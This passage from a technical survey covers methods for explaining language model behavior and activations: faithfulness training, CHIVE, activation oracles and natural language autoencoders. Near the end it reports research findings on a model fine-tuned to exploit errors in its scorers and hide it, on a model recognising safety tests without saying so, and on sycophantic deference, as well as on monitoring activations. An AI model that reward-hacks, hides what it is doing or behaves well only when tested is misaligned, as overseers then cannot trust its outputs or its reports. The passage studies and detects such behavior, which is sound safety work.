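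Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on planted cues. On the four datasets they tested with gpt-oss-120b, G-mean rose by between 31 and 48 points. On SNLI, the share of influential cues that the observer recognised rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The observer's predictions without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote. Asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well. The best of several prompts, which described the test to the model, left the large Qwen3 model 25 points below the trained version.

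In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. She asks whether this was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter and answered "no" without mentioning her opinion. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would answer "yes". It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". Training left the model as deferential as before but made the deference visible in its explanation.

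The rewriting step matters because a model that rarely mentions cues produces few good examples by itself. With rewriting, training reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score and did worse on cues the model hadn't trained on (about 67% against 81%). It also made the model's reasoning about a third longer, while training with rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

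On general questions, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that gain came from better reasoning. For SNLI and one set of ethics questions, reading the reasoning improved the observer's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points afterward. For another set of ethics questions and a set of legal questions, the observer improved even without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the observer did not improve.

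The training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks one option as incorrect. These dissuading cues changed the Qwen3 model's answers almost as often as persuading ones did (18% versus 22%). But its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading ones. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation poorly. They also found no transfer between cues and general questions. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than whatever influenced it. Hase and Potts suggest that training for faithfulness may need a wide variety of data.

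### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues try to supply that variety with CHIVE, which stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Nobody has to plant a cue or choose in advance which behavior to explain. CHIVE starts with real conversations between people and chatbots, and works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, usually 30 times each.
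2. A second model, the investigator, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. The investigator forms hypotheses about the cause. It tests them in 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. Gemma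 had evidently relied on the names, although it also worked through the arithmetic correctly.

An annotator would be unlikely to give this kind of reason. Someone who had to defend 2 to 9 as the range would probably have described the arithmetic.

Every investigation yields two kinds of training data. The first is claims about particular edits, such as "renaming the parameters would change the answer", each labeled true or false by measurement. A claim is true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. CHIVE leaves out results in between. The second is a written explanation, which Karvonen and colleagues often find compelling but do not treat as correct, because it may be partly wrong or miss an important cause. Both kinds describe the model's behavior, not its internal computation.

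The roughly 28,000 investigations for the main training set cost about $26,000, or 90 cents each, which is not much more than DeYoung and colleagues paid people to highlight a single film review.

### Training on yes-or-no outcomes

The researchers used the measured outcomes to test tools that read activations, but none of the tools helped another model predict the outcomes. They also used the outcomes to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, to make the predictions themselves. During training, each model saw one of its own answers and a claim about an edit, and had to reply "yes" or "no". Qwen3.5 had acted as its own investigator, so it could not simply have been learning from a stronger model.

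Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen, including edits to a different kind of prompt. Their AUC came within 0.03 of the AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations.

The training also helped with planted cues, which neither model had trained on. In one test, people described something they had done, asked whether it was wrong and gave their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B claimed every time that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterward, it claimed this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model never claimed it before training and claimed it in only 11% of the true cases afterward. It got better at ranking the cases by how likely the opinion was to affect its answer, but still answered "no" too often.

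These models may explain their decisions without using any information about their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict each other's behavior, using the same data from which each had learned to predict its own. A model with special access to itself should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, but neither did. Li and colleagues did find such an advantage with the same two models, in a narrower test with planted cues, and the reason for the difference is unclear. CHIVE may mostly teach a model how models like it generally behave. The model's predictions can then be accurate even if it doesn't detect what happened inside it on a particular occasion.

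Unlike human explanations, measured targets can go out of date, because they describe the model as it was before training, and training changes it. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty to keep Qwen3-8B's ordinary output close to the original. This removed nearly all of the change but did not make the predictions more accurate.

### Training on written explanations

A written explanation could point out a cause that the reader hadn't thought of. A "yes" or "no" is useful only to someone who already has an edit in mind, and anyone who can run the model could test that edit themselves. The researchers trained the same models on the investigators' reports, which list the causes with supporting experiments, then the rejected hypotheses, then a summary. To test the models on planted cues, they asked each model why it had given its answer. The table shows how often each model named the cue when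 the cue had changed its answer and when it hadn't.

| Model | Opinion had an effect | Opinion had no effect | Exam cue had an effect | Exam cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5, before | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5, after | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

The small model learned to name cues but not to distinguish whether they had affected its decision, so its explanations were no more accurate than before. If researchers had checked only whether it named influential cues, it would have appeared to improve enormously. The larger model learned to make this distinction, and the overall accuracy of its explanations rose from 59% to 68%. On exam questions, however, it also became about ten times as likely to cite a cue that had made no difference.

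The explanations did worse on CHIVE's own cases. Five observer models, from a fairly weak one to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without reading the explanations. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing wrong explanations could reduce their accuracy more.

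Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may understate what the models learned. The conversations are long, and a correct explanation may not be relevant to the particular edit an observer has to judge. When they looked only at cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often, although the same process had produced both the training data and the test.

The contrast with the yes-or-no training still fits the original objection. A model can't get a "yes" or "no" right by imitating someone's style, but most of the hundreds of words it must predict in a report depend on how investigators write. The loss again favors text that resembles the target, and a wrong claim about the effect of an edit may increase the loss no more than an unusual choice of words.

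## Describing internal activations with and without labelled examples

CHIVE's targets describe a model's behavior, not its internal activations. These are lists of thousands of numbers that each layer computes from the input, and a reader can't interpret them directly. Several groups have trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. Most of these models are supervised explainers, but a newer method relies mainly on checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

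### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer adds its results to these numbers and passes on the updated list, called an activation. The list stays the same length, so an activation from a late layer fits where an embedding would normally go. A researcher can therefore write a prompt that asks about a placeholder, such as a question mark, and replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The model processes the activation like any other embedding and writes an answer.

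For the stick pair, one could save the activation that a classifier computes at the last word, insert it into another model's prompt, and ask that model what the text is about. The prompt contains none of the pair's words, so if the answer mentions a stick, the second model either got it from the activation or guessed.

Models can describe inserted activations to some extent without special training, but not reliably. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a model's activations for a scientific document and inserted the result into a prompt for the same model. When prompted for the document's topic, the model responded that the document was empty. A prompt worded like the start of an abstract produced some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Ordinary models have never processed a late-layer activation in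 place of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes this mismatch as the problem that training on activations addresses.

### Learning from interpretability experiments

Li and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, gets its target explanations from experiments on a model. When the question is about an activation, the explainer receives the activation as well, and Li and colleagues minimise the average of

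−log p(e | v, ℓ)

where v is the inserted list of numbers, ℓ is the layer it came from and e is the answer that the experiment gave. They train explainers on three types of question.

| Question | How the researchers find the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What inputs activate this feature? | Search for the description that best predicts where the feature is active | A feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" gets the description "city names" |
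| How does replacing this activation change the output? | Replace it with one from another input and run the model again | An activation from "Rome is the capital of" goes into "Paris is the capital of", and the output may become "Italy" |
| How does removing part of the input change the output? | Remove it and run the model again | The text "Hint: B" disappears from an exam question |

A feature is a pattern that recurs in a model's activations. The features in this study came from a sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised network that breaks each activation down into a few patterns from a large set. A second language model reads a description of a feature and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. If the description is "city names", the predictions should be high for "Tokyo"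 and low for "banana".

The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features with machine-written labels. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features they had left out of training, all from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first column of the table shows a language model's rating of how similar each description is to Neuronpedia's. The other two columns show the correlation score, one for single features and one for complete activations. All scores are out of 100.

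| Explainer | Similarity to Neuronpedia, features | Correlation, features | Correlation, complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Llama model, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Its chat version, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
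| The same Llama model, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the first score, from 40.1 to 76.2. But this score favors descriptions that resemble Neuronpedia's, and only the trained models had learned from examples of those. The gains in correlation are smaller, especially for complete activations, which the explainers had not trained on. The trained model still scored higher on every measure, even though Li and colleagues gave the untrained one five attempts, each with the activation at a different strength, and kept the best. Its descriptions also predicted activity slightly better than Neuronpedia's labels, which scored 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels. Like the model that outscored the e-SNLI annotators, this one may have learned what the examples had in common and not their individual mistakes.

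Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But much of the advantage may just come from a shared activation format. The chat version, whose activations are very similar, did about as well. The 70-billion-parameter model is more capable but did worse on complete activations, even after the researchers taught it to convert the small model's activations into its own format. Without that training, it did far worse (12.6).

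A model needs few examples to learn to describe activations in a format it already uses. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final similarity score and between 80% and 89% of its final correlation scores. It already did better on every correlation measure than copying labels from the full training set. Qwen3, with the same share, reached only 35% of its own final similarity score. That share still amounts to more than 30,000 descriptions, though they were machine-written.

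For the other two types of question, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 to predict the results of experiments on itself. Each prediction had to include whether the output would change and what it would change to.

| Explainer of Qwen3 | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on the same data | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

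The hints changed the answer in about half of the cases, but untrained Qwen3 predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training evidently corrected this. But the hint test is narrow, and a model could do well on it by learning how often Qwen3 follows hints on different kinds of questions. The question and the hint are also ordinary text, so the explainer doesn't have to interpret an activation.

### Answering any question about an activation

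Feature descriptions answer the same question every time. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. In their training data, a language model writes an instruction for a chatbot, along with questions and answers about how the chatbot will behave. The researchers run the chatbot on the instruction and a conversation, save its activations and train a second model to minimise

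−log p(answer | activations, question)

In one example, a chatbot is instructed to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the user then asks whether it would like to discuss a thought-provoking idea. The second model is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the target answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Some of the activations come only from text after the instruction, so the second model has to find traces of the instruction in them.

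These targets are less directly tied to the chatbot than Li and colleagues'. They are another model's predictions of what an instruction should lead a chatbot to do, and no experiment tests whether a particular activation contains that information. If it doesn't, training teaches the second model to guess. Others may also have difficulty using the original system, since *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports that the system's released code and trained model did not reproduce the method.

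However, some of the same researchers reused the training data before CHIVE, building on it to make activation oracles, which are models meant to answer any question about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Source of the activations | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | A conversation from the LatentQA data | A short answer, such as "Formal and professional" |
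| Classification | The end of a text, such as a film review | "Yes" or "no" to a question such as whether the review is positive |
| Context prediction | Between 1 and 20 neighboring tokens in any text | The 1 to 20 tokens before or after them |

Context prediction supplies about 600,000 of the examples and needs no annotation, because the text contains the answers. It also adds useful variety. With the total held at 400,000 examples, training on a mix with 60% context prediction gave better scores on most tests than training on only the other two tasks.

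Activations from different layers vary greatly in size, so the oracle rescales each one. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation to explain, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If h has a length of 10 and v a length of 200, the formula shrinks v to a length of 10 before adding it, so that it affects the result about as strongly as h does.

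The most demanding tests measured whether an oracle could find information that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 had each learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without stating it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma 2, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On another test, which hid an instruction in encoded text, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. Other methods use only a model's text, for example by having it continue the words "The secret is". The oracles beat the best of these on two of three tests.

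These are good results for a tool that needs only one question, whereas the earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps. But at 21% accuracy, the oracle was wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses, and none of its training examples taught it to express doubt.

### Vague answers and borrowed text

The published oracles were much less useful when tested on more ordinary problems. The 2026 critique *Current activation oracles are hard to use* asked an oracle about a Qwen3 model as it reasoned through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often made up. While Qwen3 worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying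 pan, the oracle described Qwen3 as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond and considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

Even a correct answer may be based only on the words near the activation. Context prediction trains an oracle to recover the text around an activation. If that text mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle can answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty. The critique calls this text inversion. An oracle can also rely on information learned in training. When the testers asked about topics on which Chinese models tend to lie, the oracle answered at least as well with no activation in its prompt.

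The critique therefore used tests in which nearby words didn't help the oracle. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before Qwen3 wrote it. For four problems with answers from −8369 to 2408, it predicted 10 each time. In another, Qwen3 solved some puzzles with all the necessary information and others with something missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The testers inserted the same neutral words into both kinds of solution and gave the oracle the activations for those words. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. This may be partly because these activations don't contain the difference in a readable form.

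The test most relevant to explanations used about 200 questions on which Qwen3 changed its answer to match the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle detected this with an AUC of 0.60 when given the activations for the whole response. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, reached 0.77, though the testers scored it on its own training data. The probe's result suggests that the activations contained more of the relevant information than the oracle could express.

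The oracle did better on tasks closer to its training. When Qwen3 was about to go back over a step, the oracle chose the right reason from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words, though the test had only 15 questions. The oracle also detected when researchers had pushed a model's activations slightly toward a pirate's way of speaking, before the change was visible in the text. If fine-tuning shifts activations in a similar way, this may explain why oracles do well at finding secrets. A conference version of the critique, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls the limitations fixable and recommends that all future tests include a run without activations.

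### Rebuilding the activation from its description

All these oracles depend on questions with known answers. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that avoids this for most of its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both made from copies of the model they want to explain:

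1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in its prompt and writes a description z, a few short paragraphs of under 500 tokens in total.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a list of numbers ĥ, its estimate of h.
3. Training compares the two lists and adjusts both models to bring them closer together.

The loss is the squared distance between the lists, averaged over many activations:

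L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the description lets the reconstructor recover 70% of the variation, so the variance explained is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

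The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative squared reconstruction error, −‖h − ĥ‖². For openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favors those that lead to better reconstructions than the others, much as R1-Zero's training favored outputs that led to correct answers.

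The loss doesn't require a description to be true or readable. The two models could develop a shared code, as when the selector marked a positive film sentence by keeping only "The". A string of nonsense words would earn the full reward if the reconstructor could decode it.

### A supervised start

Something close to this happened when the researchers relied on reconstruction alone. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

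Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this with example explanations. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each text that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to write Opus's list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This supervised stage brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

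The method is therefore unsupervised only in its second stage. The first stage uses target explanations written by Opus, which, like the e-SNLI annotators, had no access to the activations. Opus saw only the text and was told to imagine what a model reading it might be "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions kept the style of Opus's summaries to the end of training, and a penalty discouraged the verbalizer's text from drifting too far. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer started by imitating a fluent writer.

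Writing quality declined steadily during reinforcement learning, which didn't surprise the researchers, since they hadn't rewarded good writing. Part of the decline may be avoidable. They had put the reward on a logarithmic scale, and in informal experiments without that scale, training was slower but the writing was much better at the same level of variance explained.

The descriptions don't seem to have turned into a code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so the reconstructor was mostly using their meaning.

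It is less clear how much the second stage taught the verbalizer about activations. For three Claude models, its descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, but on one classification test the score rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers used the LatentQA data to turn verbalizers from different points in training into activation oracles. The oracle made from the verbalizer taken right after the supervised stage sometimes did better than those made from later verbalizers.

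### Invented details

These pairs of models, which the researchers call natural language autoencoders, also produce false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. In principle, a false claim shouldn't help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

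Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text. Nobody can look up whether a model "suspects" something, so these rules of thumb may not hold for such claims.

The reconstructor also allows a check that activation oracles don't. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and related words to match, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to Opus's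 activation, Opus wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is fairly good evidence that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme and that the plan affected the next line, though some of the new lines made little sense.

### Coverage, leading questions and cost

A supervised explainer can train only on activations whose content somebody already knows. LatentQA uses instructions that the researchers wrote, while Li and colleagues use labelled features or experiments that someone has run. Context prediction doesn't have this limit, but it mainly teaches a model to recover text. An autoencoder can train on activations from any text, which matters most for information that nobody thought to label.

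A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model believes its user is Russian, "yes" is a reasonable guess whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 points. One test compared asking why the assistant had given an answer with asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. An autoencoder receives no question, so an unexpected statement in its output is stronger evidence. But a user can't ask it about anything in particular, and its output may leave out what the user wants to know.

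The autoencoder's descriptions helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian from early in the text, before any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

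A language model might have guessed the cause anyway. The CHIVE researchers described this behavior to two older Claude models without giving them any activations or explanations. Karvonen and colleagues report that one model included faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The results were similar for three other cases that the autoencoder had helped to explain. However, the descriptions pointed to one of the guesses, and a list of guesses alone doesn't show which is right.

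The oracles need much less compute. Training one took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage of the autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for anything longer. An oracle can take many activations at once and give one short answer.

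### Do the descriptions help to predict behavior?

The CHIVE researchers tested whether either kind of tool helps an observer predict what a model will do. All four had worked on activation oracles and three on the autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation with Gemma 3 and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behavior, then estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs it could also use a tool up to five times, either by questioning an activation oracle or by requesting the autoencoder's descriptions of up to 32 tokens at a time.

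Neither tool helped. Over 1,294 claims, Opus's AUC was 0.005 lower with the oracle and 0.012 lower with the autoencoder than with the conversation alone, differences small enough to be due to chance. A sparse autoencoder didn't help either. The result was the same for a second target model, for observers from OpenAI and Google, and when the observers used the tools more or less often. The researchers also had another Claude model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

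The tools did change Opus's predictions, but the changes for the worse cancelled out those for the better. To find out why, the researchers examined the autoencoder's descriptions. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it led to, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where it did. In the randomNum case, a description might mention the parameter names and the wrong range, both of which Opus could already read in the conversation, without connecting them.

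This fits how the tools were trained. The LatentQA answers describe instructions, context prediction rewards recovering words, and the autoencoder's reward depends on what is in an activation, not on what it will cause. Among the methods in this section, only Li and colleagues' intervention experiments use targets that describe effects. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the existing tools on CHIVE's results, though they say activations alone may not contain enough information about causes.

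The tools do help to find secrets that fine-tuning has put into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. An AI investigator with an autoencoder could identify this root cause of the model's habits without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes even named the invented research paper where Haiku had learned about the errors. Such a secret stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it, whereas the causes of CHIVE's everyday behaviors were already in the prompt. The choice of layer also mattered, since the descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not the reason behind them.

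CHIVE's test also has limits. The observer could only read activations, not change them, so it could not run experiments like the one with the rabbit. An experiment can also settle every claim in the test, so the test doesn't cover the cases where such tools are most needed.

A better example of that need is a model that recognises a safety test and behaves well because of it, without mentioning the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and on the tests it tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track something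 real, but nobody knows the true rate. It also missed cases on a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, where the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Opus openly expressed awareness, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

Anthropic used its autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Such checks may matter more if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring of activations.
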